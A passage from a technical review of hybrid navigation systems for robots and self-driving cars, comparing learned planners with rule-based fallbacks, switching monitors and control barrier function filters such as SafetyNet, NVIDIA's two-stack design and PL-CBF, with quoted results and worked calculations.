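Goldsztejn and Brafman finished training the policy before they tuned the supervisor. If they had trained both together, the fallback could have stepped in whenever the policy drove at a person. The policy would then never have collided or received the penalty, and it could have learned to drive at people at full speed and rely on the fallback to brake. Training the policy first makes it learn to avoid obstacles by itself, and a designer can inspect its faults before adding a fallback that could hide them.

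They contrast their approach with the Naver system, in which they say the neural planner and the switch are trained together. But according to the Naver paper, its neural planner was also trained first, and the switch was trained afterwards in different buildings. Only a copy of the image-processing layers was trained together with the switch, which may have caused the confusion.

The Naver team was also more careful about where it tested. Goldsztejn and Brafman trained the policy, tuned the supervisor and ran the simulated tests in a hospital environment, and they describe no separate building for testing. Their supervisor may therefore fit the policy's mistakes in familiar rooms better than its mistakes in a new place.

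### Does it guarantee safety?

The measurements in *Bridging the Gap* do not support its abstract's claim that the method guarantees safety. The table shows how often the robot was in a critical situation (within 30 centimetres of an obstacle), with 95% confidence intervals.

| Controller in simulation | Critical situations |
|---|---|
| Policy without a teacher | 20.4% ± 10.9 |
| Policy guided by the dynamic window approach | 11.4% ± 6.2 |
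| Dynamic window approach | 4.8% ± 3.3 |
| Guided policy with supervisor | 3.5% ± 0.7 |

The supervisor clearly made the guided policy safer, but critical situations still occurred. The improvement over the dynamic window approach is within the margin of error. A separate penalty for driving fast within half a metre of an obstacle was no lower with the supervisor (89.5 points) than without it (83.5), so the supervisor seems to help only in the closest encounters.

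The argument for the fallback is that A* supplies a route free of stationary obstacles and that, at 0.5 m/s, the robot gives people time to get out of the way. Avoiding collisions with people therefore depends on them moving. With the delivery robot's brakes and a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a robot at this speed needs a gap of almost 1.1 metres to stop before someone walking towards it at 1.5 m/s reaches it. Pure pursuit does not check for this gap. A further rule makes the robot reverse if anything comes within 30 centimetres, but the person covers that distance in 0.2 seconds. As the paper states this rule, it would also apply to an obstacle behind the robot, and reversing would then move the robot towards the obstacle.

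The robot also needs room to slow down during the handover. Braking at 1 m/s² from 1.5 m/s to the fallback's normal speed of 0.5 m/s takes 1 metre, and the robot travels another 15 centimetres during the reaction time. If the supervisor acts when an obstacle is 1.3 metres away and the robot keeps heading for it, only 15 centimetres are left when the robot reaches 0.5 m/s.

The new system also did better in tests on a real robot in university corridors and halls. In nine trials with each controller, people had to take over by remote control about twice in total with the new system and about twelve times with the dynamic window approach. They pressed a button to show dissatisfaction 4.7% of the time with the new system, compared with 13.6% with the dynamic window approach. But two interventions in nine trials are hard to reconcile with guaranteed safety, and the team did not test the policy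 on the robot without its supervisor, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from switching.

The robot also oscillated more than with the dynamic window approach, which Goldsztejn and Brafman attribute to the switching. The speed-dependent radius may contribute to this. When the fallback slows the robot, the radius shrinks and the obstacle can end up outside it. The network then regains control and speeds the robot up, the radius grows, and the fallback takes over again. A separate, larger radius for returning control to the network would break this loop.

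### Which planner is the safe one?

The three groups ran similar pairs of planners and drew different conclusions about which one to trust when the robot is in difficulty.

| Study | Planner that takes over in difficulty | Reason given | Condition that favoured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dey and colleagues | Either one, as the trained switch decides | Each fails in different scenes | Camera-based map that keeps every false obstacle |
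| Sharma and colleagues | The learned planner | It avoids unexpected obstacles better | Classical planner without global replanning |
| Goldsztejn and Brafman | The classical planner | It is slow and follows a collision-free route | Fallback speed of 0.5 m/s |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between individual planners, not between classical and learned planners in general. Nokia's work treats the dynamic window approach as untrustworthy, while Ben-Gurion's uses it as the teacher for a learned planner. Even the Ben-Gurion system doesn't rely on it to take over in an emergency.

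Collision rates varied widely among both classical and learned planners in the simulated hospital tasks that Feng and colleagues used to test their learned recovery policy. ORCA, a classical planner, collided in most of the tasks. The version of MPPI (model predictive path integral control) that comes with Nav2, also a classical planner, collided in 3.3%, the lowest rate of all the methods. MPPI tries many slightly different short trajectories and blends the good ones. Learned policies without a recovery layer collided in 25.6% to 61.1% of tasks.

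MPPI reached the goal in only 35.6% of the tasks, because it ran out of time in most of the others. That would be a poor result for a main planner, but excessive caution does less harm than collisions in a fallback that steers for a few seconds and then returns control. Feng and colleagues did not test MPPI as a fallback, and it may well leave the robot standing in front of the obstacle that triggered the switch.

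The type of uncertainty also matters. In the sprinkler field, Iceland and colleagues found that the classical planners did better when hazards moved predictably, but the learned policy matched or beat a slower classical method when hazards moved unpredictably. Sharma and colleagues chose the learned planner for obstacles that appear unexpectedly, and the Ben-Gurion fallback avoids much of the problem by driving slowly. Whether the classical or the learned planner is the better choice when in doubt therefore depends on conditions such as how predictable the obstacles are and how fast the robot drives.

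### Trained switches since 2025

In *When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026), a switch either lets the learned policy act for one step or calls A* for a short, medium or long plan. Its inputs are the distance to the goal, its previous choice and a measure of how much four copies of the policy disagree, each for the current moment and the three before it. The switch does not receive the camera image, because it would then have the same problem with unfamiliar scenes as the policy.

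They also penalize planning time, which earlier switches such as Naver's left out. Each step the robot takes adds one unit to the penalty, and computing each step of a plan adds another half unit. Following a ten-step plan therefore adds 15 units, while ten steps by the policy add 10. In the Naver system, choosing the neural planner saves no time, because both planners run anyway.

The switch was trained by reinforcement learning to minimise the total cost. The table shows the average cost per episode for the two simulated tasks, out of five, that involve moving through a space with obstacles.

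| Controller | Maze | Open space with obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 56.2 | 140.8 |
| Best fixed plan length | 24.5 | 41.2 |
| Trained switch | 19.3 | 39.6 |
| Trained switch without the measure of disagreement | 25.0 | 41.2 |

Without the measure of disagreement between copies of the policy, the switch does no better than a planner that always plans the same number of steps ahead. Nearly all the benefit of switching in these two tasks therefore depends on this estimate of the policy's uncertainty. The estimate misses mistakes that all the copies share, which limits the method.

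In a further experiment, the policy kept learning from the plans that A* produced. As it improved, the four copies agreed more often, and the switch gradually stopped calling the planner. This saves time, but it would be dangerous in a safety monitor, which has to be ready for situations that have not come up for a long time.

Labiosa and Hanna gave A* a perfect model of each task, and nothing else moved while it planned. Neither condition holds in an office. When they made the outcome of actions slightly random, the switch chose the policy for about 70% of its decisions instead of 45%, mainly because it stopped choosing long plans. The robot executes each plan to the end without looking again, so small errors accumulate. Less error would build up in a navigation system that replans once a second.

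Other recent work looks at what the fallback should aim for. When the camera image looks unfamiliar, the InFeR system by Wang and colleagues uses a hand-written recovery routine instead of a general planner. The routine moves the robot away from whatever caused the alarm, then nudges it until the image looks familiar again. Wang and colleagues wrote it by hand because their recordings contained only successful drives, from which a network cannot learn how to recover. Feng and colleagues could simulate failures, so they trained a recovery policy. It loses points if the main policy collides or runs out of time after getting control back, so it learns to return the robot in a state from which the journey can continue. Neither planner had to do this under any of the three earlier switches.

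Two surveys of 2026 treat switching as one established option among several. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes a robot with three levels: a simple feedback controller for easy stretches, a learned planner for complicated ones and a cautious policy for emergencies. Shen, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments*, warn that such hybrids are sensitive to how the parts connect and to how well the learned part copes with new situations. *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* illustrates the second risk: a learned policy on its own succeeded in only 46% of trials once the obstacles differed from those in training. The policy held up better when it was used only to guide an optimising planner.

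Some designers avoid the switch by placing the network inside the classical planner. In *Learning-Based Navigation for Indoor Mobile Robots* (2026), the network may choose only among the velocities that the dynamic window approach classifies as feasible. In *D3DWA* (2026), the classical planner chooses the velocity, and at every control step a network adjusts the planner's scoring weights and how far ahead it looks. With both adjustments, the planner was the only one in the comparison to reach every goal in eight simulated environments. A version that adjusted only the weights failed in some of those environments and ran out of time in one of three set-ups on a real robot.

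Sharma and colleagues found at Nokia that looking further ahead did not help, but they tuned one setting at a time and kept it fixed during a run. This network can look a short way ahead beside an obstacle and further in the open, which may explain the apparent conflict between the two results. The network cannot switch off the classical collision check, so no monitor has to catch a bad output in time. However, the robot still plans one arc at a time, and the check treats a walking person as a stationary obstacle.

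## Self-driving cars with a learned planner and a rule-based check

Developers of self-driving cars have adopted much the same arrangement as the indoor teams, with a learned planner that does most of the driving and a rule-based layer that can overrule it. They have done so even though a car that brakes in traffic for an obstacle that isn't there may be hit from behind, whereas an indoor robot that makes the same mistake usually loses a few seconds.

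### What a road adds to the fallback's task

Suppose a car is driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and another follows 15 metres behind at the same speed. The first car's fallback planner brakes at 7.5 m/s², close to the limit of the tyres, and stops the car in 15 metres. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes just as hard. The second car needs 22.5 + 15 = 37.5 metres to stop but has only 30, so it hits the first one at about 10.6 m/s (38 km/h).

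If the fallback brakes at 3 m/s² instead, the gap shrinks by less than 6 metres and nobody crashes. But the first car needs 37.5 metres to stop, which is too far if a child has run into the road. Hard braking makes sense only for a real danger, so false alarms do much more harm on a road than in a corridor.

Stopping can also be wrong because of where the car is. On a ride through San Francisco, a reporter for Quartz came upon a delivery van that had stopped to unload, with a bus coming the other way and pedestrians crossing between them. A car has to enter the bus's lane to pass the van. If the fallback takes over while the car is halfway past the van and stops it there, the car is left in front of the bus. The state is recoverable only if the car can finish passing or drop back behind the van in time, which depends partly on what the bus driver does.

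Traffic rules further restrict the fallback planner. A robot in an open hall can dodge into any free space, but a car may not enter the free space beyond a red light. The rules also make other drivers easier to predict, as long as those drivers obey them.

### SafetyNet: propose, check, replace

In *SafetyNet* (2021), Vitelli, Chang and colleagues described a car that drove through downtown San Francisco with a learned planner and a rule-based fallback layer. They worked at Level 5, a self-driving division of the Toyota company Woven Planet.

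Other software first detects the surrounding vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and the network receives their positions, sizes and recent movements rather than camera images. The network also receives a detailed map, the traffic lights and the route. It outputs a trajectory, which is a list of the positions, headings and speeds that the car should have over the next few seconds.

To keep the trajectory physically plausible, the network predicts only two quantities for each moment: the jerk j, which is the rate at which the acceleration changes, and the curvature k, which is 1 divided by the turning radius. A simple vehicle model computes the rest from

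$$\dot a = j,\quad \dot v = a,\quad \dot\theta = k\,v,\quad \dot x = v\cos\theta,\quad \dot y = v\sin\theta,$$

where a is the acceleration, v the speed, θ the heading and (x, y) the position. The model also clips extreme values, so the planned car can't jump sideways.

The team trained the network to imitate 300 hours of human driving. To counter drift, the training program sometimes displaced the car from its recorded position, so the network also learned from positions the drivers had avoided.

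The fallback layer tests each proposed trajectory in three ways.

| Kind of check | What the layer examines |
|---|---|
| Physical feasibility | Forward acceleration and jerk, sideways acceleration, curvature, how fast the curvature changes, and that rate times the speed |
| Legality | Stop signs, red lights, right of way, and whether the car stays on the drivable surface |
| Likelihood of a collision | Overlap with the predicted positions of other road users, distance to them, time to collision, and time headway |

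Time headway is how long the car would take, at its present speed, to reach the place where the vehicle ahead is now. For the overlap test, the program marks the predicted positions of other road users on a grid and checks whether the car would cover a cell at the same moment as one of them.

A trajectory counts as infeasible if it fails any check. The checks are not ranked by importance, so a trajectory that leaves the drivable surface to avoid a pedestrian is infeasible, as is one that hits the pedestrian.

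If the trajectory passes, the car follows it. If it fails, the layer generates a set of alternatives that follow the lane. Some keep a steady speed, some keep a distance to the vehicle ahead, and some make an emergency stop. The layer applies the same checks to all of them and chooses the one closest to the network's plan,

$$\tau = \arg\min_{\tau^i} \lVert \bar\tau - \tau^i \rVert_2,$$

where τ̄ is the network's trajectory and the τⁱ are the alternatives that passed.

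For example, a car might be driving at 10 m/s, 15 metres behind another doing 5 m/s. The network's plan is to hold speed, which would put the car at 10, 20 and 30 metres after one, two and three seconds. The slower car will also be at 30 metres after three seconds, so the plan fails the check. One alternative slows gently to 5 m/s and reaches 9, 16 and 21.25 metres. An emergency stop at 5 m/s² reaches 7.5, 10 and 10 metres. Counting only these positions, the gentle option differs from the network's plan by 9.7 metres and the emergency stop by 22.5 metres, so the layer chooses the gentle one.

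This rule avoids needless emergency stops, but it may not choose the safest alternative, because the size of the safety margin does not affect the choice among trajectories that pass the checks.

The paper gives no rule for what to do if every alternative fails, which could happen. The team typically set the limits on braking and jerk for comfort, and an emergency stop may exceed them. The stop may also fail the collision check if the software predicts that the car behind will keep its speed. An engineer copying the design would need a last resort that requires no approval, such as the controller that Jäger and colleagues' monitor stores from its previous check.

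### Fewer collisions, slower driving

Vitelli and colleagues tested the system on 80 hours of recorded driving held out from training and split into 25-second scenes. A simulator replayed each scene, with the system steering the car in place of the human driver. The table gives the number of events per 1,000 simulated miles.

| Event | Network alone | With the fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collision (closer than 5 cm) | 91.5 | 4.6 |
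| Close call | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving much more slowly than the human did | 213.9 | 277.0 |
| Leaving the route | 0 | 0 |

Collisions fell by 95%. Close calls fell by only 40%, partly because scenes with a collision do not count as close calls, so some of the collisions that the layer prevented may have become close calls. Uncomfortable braking fell by 92%, probably because the layer rejects trajectories with too much jerk. But timid driving became 29.5% more frequent, which the team considers a necessary trade-off.

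With the layer, the car still collided about once every 217 miles. The paper refers to safety guarantees, but the layer can guarantee only that a trajectory passed the checks, which depend on predictions of what other people will do. The exact collision rate is also uncertain. If the recorded cars averaged 15 miles per hour, the 80 hours of driving covered 1,200 miles, and the rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles is based on five or six collisions.

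The simulation is a poor test of whether fallback braking causes crashes. The simulated vehicles follow their recorded paths but adjust their speed to avoid collisions. A simulated vehicle behind the self-driving car therefore responds to a sudden stop more reliably than a distracted driver would.

The team also didn't test the rule-based trajectories without the network, so although the results show how much the rule-based layer adds, they don't show how much the network contributes.

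### An immature network behind a good collision count

Vitelli and colleagues trained versions of the network on 5, 50, 150 and 300 hours of driving, then compared each version's planned position four seconds ahead with the human driver's. The average error fell from 2.52 metres with 5 hours of data to 1.53 with 50 and 1.22 with 150, but doubling the data to 300 hours reduced it only to 1.18.

Without the fallback layer, networks trained on less than 50 hours of data collided far more often, left the route, or did not move. With the layer, collisions were close to zero for every amount of training data. The team concludes that even immature networks are safe to deploy with the layer, which would speed up development.

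The same result means that developers can learn very little about the network from the complete system's collision count. A team that watched only this number could replace a good network with a bad one and not notice. For a similar reason, Goldsztejn and Brafman wanted to inspect their indoor policy before they added a fallback. SafetyNet's developers can come to rely on the rule-based layer, although the network can't learn to do so because it trains only on recordings of human drivers.

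A worse network is also likely to get into situations that the layer's checks miss more often. With the best network, the layer failed to prevent about one collision in twenty. If it missed the same share with a network that collided five times as often on its own, the car would have 23 collisions per 1,000 miles. The simulations showed no such increase, but a few dozen hours of driving may not include the rare combinations that the checks miss. Developers therefore need to know how the network drives in simulation without the layer, and how often the layer has to intervene.

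The main causes of intervention were trajectories that left the drivable surface, touched the predicted position of another road user, left too small a gap, changed the steering too abruptly or hit a stationary obstacle. The team examined these cases by hand and found that the network cut corners and did not adequately account for the size of large vehicles, treating a bus as if it were about as long as a car. Near traffic lights, it sometimes failed to yield to oncoming traffic. The team traced this failure to the displaced positions used in training to remedy drift.

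The layer missed some dangers. In one simulated case, the car was driving close to the center line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The network's last trajectory had passed every check because the layer set no minimum distance to the line. By the time a trajectory failed a check, no alternative could keep a comfortable distance from the oncoming vehicle. The layer might have handed over control earlier if it had tested for recoverable states.

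The team then drove more than 150 miles on public roads in San Francisco, with safety drivers on board. The fallback layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. That figure includes any false alarms, so it does not measure how often the network was dangerous. The paper does not report how often the safety drivers intervened. At the collision rates from simulation, we would expect about 14 collisions in 150 miles with the network alone and 0.7 with the fallback layer, so even a drive without a crash could not confirm the lower rate.

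### NVIDIA's two stacks in a Mercedes-Benz

NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz developed a driving system that first appeared in the CLA, an electric saloon. NVIDIA describes two "stacks", each a chain of software from perception to planning. The end-to-end stack uses a neural network to turn sensor data directly into a driving path. It runs Alpamayo, a model that combines images, language and driving actions. NVIDIA calls the classical stack "safety-certified" but doesn't name the certificate on its product page. According to NVIDIA's CLA announcement, the end-to-end stack handles the core driving, while the classical stack adds redundancy and guardrails.

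Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, gave the reason for the classical stack during a filmed drive, saying of Alpamayo that "we don't know what it can't do" (Hawkins, *Nvidia's head of autonomous driving opens up about his plan*). Huang also called the combination of the two unique, but Hawkins points out that other companies also pair end-to-end networks with explicit safety rules.

Separate perception could be an important advance over SafetyNet, whose network and checks both use the same list of detected objects. If a cyclist is missing from that list, both miss the cyclist. NVIDIA claims redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. But both stacks run on a single chip, according to RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026). A fault in that chip could disable both the network and its fallback unless other hardware can take over.

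The company's executives have described the choice between the stacks in two ways. In January 2026, TechInformed quoted Huang as saying that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns the car to the simpler system when confidence is low. RoboHorizon reports that in a company video from the same month, vice president Sarah Tariq said the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the AI model's.

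These descriptions could fit a single design, but each method has a different weakness when used alone. If the evaluator relies on the network's confidence, it will miss mistakes the network is confident about. If it compares two paths, it may catch those mistakes, but giving comfort too much weight could make it choose a smooth path close to a cyclist over a safer one with harder braking. SafetyNet avoids this by comparing only paths that have passed its safety checks.

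None of these accounts explains how the evaluator measures confidence, what the threshold is, when the network gets control back, or what happens if both paths are dangerous. SafetyNet reports that its fallback was in control for 7.9% of driving time. NVIDIA's pages give no such figure, so an outsider can't judge how much the classical stack contributes.

NVIDIA uses "Halos" for its whole safety programme, from chips to inspections, but Turing Post found that an executive also used the name for just the classical guardrails in the car. A claim about Halos may therefore refer to either the programme or the guardrails.

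### What drivers could use by November 2026

NVIDIA expected in January 2026 to launch the car in the United States within three months and in Europe in the second quarter, according to TechInformed. The city-driving feature, MB.Drive Assist Pro, took longer. Bierenkoven reported in mid-November, in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*, that selected owners in California would get early access in December, with the rest of the country following in spring 2027. In Germany, Mercedes-Benz planned to start with selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich at the end of 2026 and take orders from the first half of 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *Mercedes-Benz Introduces MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO To Make City Driving Easier From 2027* (2026). La Rocco wrote in October, in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin*, that the system had already started in China and North America,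 which conflicts with the American dates in Bierenkoven's later report.

Mercedes-Benz classifies the feature as Level 2 driver assistance. At this level, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and step in when necessary. The driver is therefore a further fallback behind both stacks, much like the safety drivers in the SafetyNet tests.

The CLA also won a safety award from Euro NCAP, a European organisation that crash-tests new cars, and NVIDIA linked it to its two-stack design. According to EVMagz, the scores cover protection of adults, children and vulnerable road users, plus safety assistance systems. To qualify, a car must earn five stars with its standard equipment. The award may well reflect good emergency braking, but it does not measure whether an evaluator chooses correctly between two driving stacks. Euro NCAP tested the car in 2025, before European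 customers could use the city-driving feature.

Reporters tried the feature in San Francisco before its release, at demonstrations by Mercedes-Benz. Bierenkoven drove for 45 minutes with a company engineer on board and had to take over at a construction site. Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system* reports one intervention in almost an hour, when the car got stuck at an intersection. Jalopnik's *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, written after a trip that Mercedes-Benz paid for, reports two interventions in an hour. Once the car moved into the oncoming lane to pass a stopped bus without enough room to pull in ahead of it. The other time it detected a stop sign that did not exist and gradually stopped in the middle of the street.

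That makes at least four interventions in about two and three-quarter hours, which is far too little driving to estimate a reliable rate. The articles also do not report which stack was steering, so the phantom stop sign could have been a mistake by the network or a false alarm by the classical stack. A real test of the switch would record every change of control, the reason for it and what the other stack would have done.

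### Trips that are safe but impossible to complete

A car that is stuck at an intersection or has just missed its exit can pass every collision test. Suppose an electric car has enough charge for 10 kilometres and its route is 9 kilometres long. The planner stays in the wrong lane and misses the exit, and taking the next one makes the route 13 kilometres, so the car can no longer reach its destination. SafetyNet's checks would not have prevented this, because staying in the lane is legal, physically feasible and free of collisions.

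In June 2026, Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, proposed a monitor that also checks whether the car can still complete its trip. A mission consists of checkpoints the car must pass, a destination, areas it must not enter and a limited fuel budget. The monitor predicts the results of a command over the next H steps and accepts it only if

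$$(\hat x_{t+k}, \hat z_{t+k}) \in S_p \cap S_m \quad \text{for } k = 1,\dots,H.$$

Here x̂ is the predicted state of the car and ẑ its predicted progress on the mission. S_p contains the safe states, in which the car is far enough from other vehicles and the edge of the road. S_m contains the states from which the car can still complete the mission. If any predicted step falls outside either set, a fallback controller takes over, keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

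Tsai and Hariri tested this in a simple highway simulator. They introduced faults that made the planner skip checkpoints, enter forbidden areas or waste its budget. They used the same 108 runs for each method.

| Method | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Fallback activations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty planner alone | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Mission check of the current state only | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
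| Collision check that looks ahead | 48% | 0% | 2.8 |
| ORCA | 40% | 0% | 49.6 |
| Simplex architecture with collision checks | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Mission and collision check that looks ahead | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The zeros for the collision-based methods follow from the test's design, since those methods have no information about checkpoints or budgets. Comparing the two mission checks is more useful. When it checked only the current state, the monitor detected 41% of the faults but completed no more missions than the faulty planner alone, because it often acted when the mission could no longer be completed.

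The car's performance therefore depends heavily on how far ahead the monitor predicts. With a one-step prediction, the car completed 52% of its missions and the fallback activated 16.8 times per run. With four steps, the car completed 72% and the fallback activated 5.2 times, and adding more steps brought almost no further gain. In the example of the missed exit, the prediction has to extend to the exit while the car can still change lanes.

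A monitor that looks ahead can also reject feasible commands. In runs without faults, the monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of them, with no clear trend as it predicted further ahead. These rates are very uncertain because the reported averages are all consistent with there having been only six runs per setting.

The main experiment used a rule-based planner with artificial faults, not a learned one. Tsai and Hariri added a small trial with a neural network that was pretrained for highway driving and had no information about the missions. In 36 runs per method, the network completed 28% of its missions alone, 25% with a collision check and 75% with the mission check. The gain from the mission check is much larger than the margins of error, which are about 15 percentage points, but a large improvement was easy to achieve because the network had never been trained for the task.

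The fallback was the weak part of the system. Tsai and Hariri examined 30 runs that failed despite the mission check, and the fallback had taken over in every one. In 24 of these runs the car also violated the ordinary safety limits, and 21 took place in dense traffic. The fallback keeps the car in its lane and slows it down, which cannot bring it back to a missed checkpoint and may leave it in the wrong lane for the next exit. Tsai and Hariri plan to add stronger recovery manoeuvres and replanning, and a route search such as A* is an obvious candidate for the replanning.

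## A hospital corridor where stopping is not safe

Many fallbacks, like the one Tsai and Hariri tested, slow or stop the vehicle. Stopping protects a robot only if whatever is coming towards it can also stop or go around it. In *Policy Library CBF*, Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) simulated a corridor where neither is possible because stretchers fill the passage.

The stretchers move at 3.0 m/s and the robot at 2.85 m/s. If the robot stops when they are 15 metres away, they reach it in five seconds. If it drives back the way it came, they gain 15 centimetres on it every second, so a lead of three metres lasts 20 seconds. The robot has to leave its route and enter a side room to escape permanently.

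The paper came out in May 2026, and a revision in November added the corridor scenario. Its method, PL-CBF (policy library control barrier function), is a filter between the robot's ordinary controller and its motors. In the corridor, that controller follows waypoints from A*, so the filter is applied to a classical planner. The paper doesn't test a learned policy.

### Control barrier functions

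A control barrier function is a number h, computed from the robot's state, that is positive when the robot is safely inside a set of permitted states and zero at the edge of that set. Ames, Coogan and colleagues, in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. A robot that starts inside the set never leaves it if h does not fall at the edge. A controller that used only this rule could drive at full speed up to the edge and would then have to stop dead. The modern condition therefore limits how fast h may fall everywhere in the set:

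$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h.$$

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The smaller h is, the more slowly it may fall. (The general version replaces αh with any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero.)

Suppose the delivery robot could change its speed instantly, and let h be its distance from a closed door in metres. With α = 1 per second, the robot may drive towards the door at up to 2 m/s from two metres away and up to 1 m/s from one metre away. If its network outputs 1.5 m/s at one metre, the filter sends 1 m/s to the motors. The filter always finds the permitted command closest to the network's by solving a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program. If a disturbance pushes the robot past the edge, h becomes negative and the condition requires h to increase, so the robot moves back.

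The function h is a control barrier function only if the robot can always carry out some command that satisfies the condition. For a real robot, the distance to the door does not qualify. At 1.5 m/s and one metre from the door, the robot would have to slow to 1 m/s at once to satisfy the condition. But with brakes of 1 m/s², it needs 1.125 metres to stop, so it will hit the door whatever it does. The hard part is finding a function that accounts for the motors' limits.

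### Simulating a fallback manoeuvre

One solution is to replace the present distance with the smallest distance that would occur if the robot began a fallback manoeuvre now. A program simulates the manoeuvre for T seconds and records

$$H(x) = \min_{0 \le \tau \le T} h(x_\tau),$$

where x_τ is the predicted state after τ seconds. If H is positive, the manoeuvre keeps the robot safe for at least T seconds, so the present state is recoverable for that long. Knoedler, So and colleagues (2024), in *Safety on the Fly*, explain that with an unlimited horizon H is a valid control barrier function whatever the manoeuvre, though a poor one makes the filter more cautious.

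If the manoeuvre is full braking, the robot's distance from the door is d and its speed is v, then H = d − v²/(2b), where b is the braking rate. Putting this into the condition gives a limit on the acceleration a that the network may command:

$$a \le b\left(\frac{\alpha H}{v} - 1\right).$$

When the robot is three metres from the door and moving at 1.5 m/s, H is 1.875 metres and the network may accelerate it by up to 0.25 m/s². At two metres and the same speed, H is 0.875 metres and the robot must brake at 0.42 m/s² or more. When H reaches zero, the robot must brake fully. The robot therefore slows down gradually, whereas a Simplex monitor leaves the network in control until the last safe moment and then switches completely to the fallback.

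*Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) describes a filter of this type with one fixed fallback, and reports that a good fallback often makes the set of certified states nearly as large as it can be. But *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in such filters, which test whether the fallback would work but not whether the ordinary controller would stay safe if it carried on. If the fallback is a stop and the robot is about to leave the corridor through an open door, the filter may slow it down needlessly and keep it in the stretchers' path for longer.

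### A library of manoeuvres

PL-CBF simulates many manoeuvres in every control cycle. Some are fixed, such as stopping or driving in a given direction. The program generates others while the robot is driving, such as entering a side room that is now within reach. The library also contains the ordinary controller itself. In each cycle, the filter does the following:

1. Simulate every manoeuvre from the present state, all in parallel. In the corridor, each simulation covers 7.2 seconds.
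2. Drop the manoeuvres that lead to a collision in that time, and those whose condition no available command can satisfy.
3. For each remaining manoeuvre, calculate how large a share of the available commands its condition permits.
4. Keep the condition that permits the largest share.
5. Among the commands it permits, send the motors the one closest to what the ordinary controller asked for.

The robot uses the selected manoeuvre only to set the condition in step 5 and doesn't carry it out. If the ordinary command already satisfies that condition, the filter doesn't change the command.

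Kim and colleagues call the share in step 3 the volume of the admissible control set. The braking robot's acceleration can lie anywhere between −1 and 1 m/s², and the condition permits 63% of that range at three metres from the door and 29% at two metres. The volume therefore shrinks as the robot has less room left to brake.

Earlier systems also used several fallbacks. Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot had two. *A Learning-Based Framework for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) used three, including one that reversed away from the obstacle, and chose between them with a learned rule. PL-CBF's main contribution is its method for choosing a fallback.

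### Why the smallest correction is the wrong choice

In the corridor, Kim and colleagues compared PL-CBF with two methods that choose, from several safe manoeuvres, the one that changes the present command least. This rule tends to keep the robot on its route until the approaching stretchers leave too little time or space for an escape.

Suppose one side room is close by and another is further along the corridor. The robot can accelerate at up to 1 m/s² in any direction along or across the corridor, and its ordinary controller commands 0.8 m/s² straight ahead. To reach the far room before the stretchers, the robot must accelerate at 0.6 m/s² or more. To turn into the near room, it must accelerate at no more than 0.5 m/s².

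| Manoeuvre | Condition on forward acceleration | Share of commands permitted | Correction needed now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the far room | At least 0.6 m/s² | 20% | None |
| Enter the near room | At most 0.5 m/s² | 75% | 0.3 m/s² |

The smallest-correction rule selects the far room because the robot is already moving as that manoeuvre requires. The robot speeds past the near door, and its safety then depends on accelerating hard all the way to the far one. If a wheel slips or the stretchers are slightly faster than expected, it has no other escape. The volume rule selects the near room, which requires a small correction now.

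The correction is small because the filter evaluates one control cycle at a time, and putting off an escape for a single cycle does almost no harm. SafetyNet's rule for choosing among alternatives is also biased towards carrying on, although it compares trajectories several seconds long and should therefore reflect some of the delayed harm.

The volume rule lets the filter act early, but it can also make the filter correct a harmless command. Kim and colleagues included the ordinary controller in the library so that the filter would not interfere when that controller is safe and the other manoeuvres are barely feasible. But if another manoeuvre allows more commands, the filter uses that manoeuvre's condition, which may exclude the ordinary command.

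### Results with one manoeuvre and with many

In the simplest comparison, a point moves on a plane at 2 m/s towards a disc-shaped obstacle and can accelerate by at most 0.5 m/s² in each direction. Kim and colleagues could compute every state from which some sequence of commands avoids the disc, which gave them a reference. They tested filters with a single fallback, first stopping and then swerving to one side. Each fallback certified some starting positions that the other did not. PL-CBF, which had both fallbacks plus a swerve to the opposite side and the ordinary controller, recovered the largest safe set.

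A calculation with a disc of one metre radius shows why. If the point is heading for a spot half a metre below the disc's centre, it needs 4.0 metres to stop, 4.3 metres to swerve over the top and 2.1 metres to swerve underneath. From three metres away, a filter that checks only stopping and swerving over the top finds no escape, although the point has ample room to swerve underneath.

Three harder simulations test the full range of methods. On a three-lane highway, a car at 10 m/s meets one or two obstacles on a patch of black ice, where the tyres have a quarter of their normal grip. In a warehouse, a drone flies between waypoints among 45 moving obstacles that it detects only at close range. In the third, a drone with a more realistic flight model crosses a space with 48 moving spheres. The table gives the share of 100 runs that ended in a collision or with no permitted command. For the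 single-fallback methods on the highway, it shows the best result from stopping, changing to the left lane or changing to the right.

| Method | Fallbacks | Highway | Warehouse | Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive shielding | One, full handover | 73% | 77% | 100% |
| gatekeeper | One, full handover | 76% | 68% | 100% |
| Backup CBF | One, corrects the command | 34% | 74% | 15% |
| Policy CBF (Knoedler and colleagues) | One, corrects the command | 14% | 75% | 1% |
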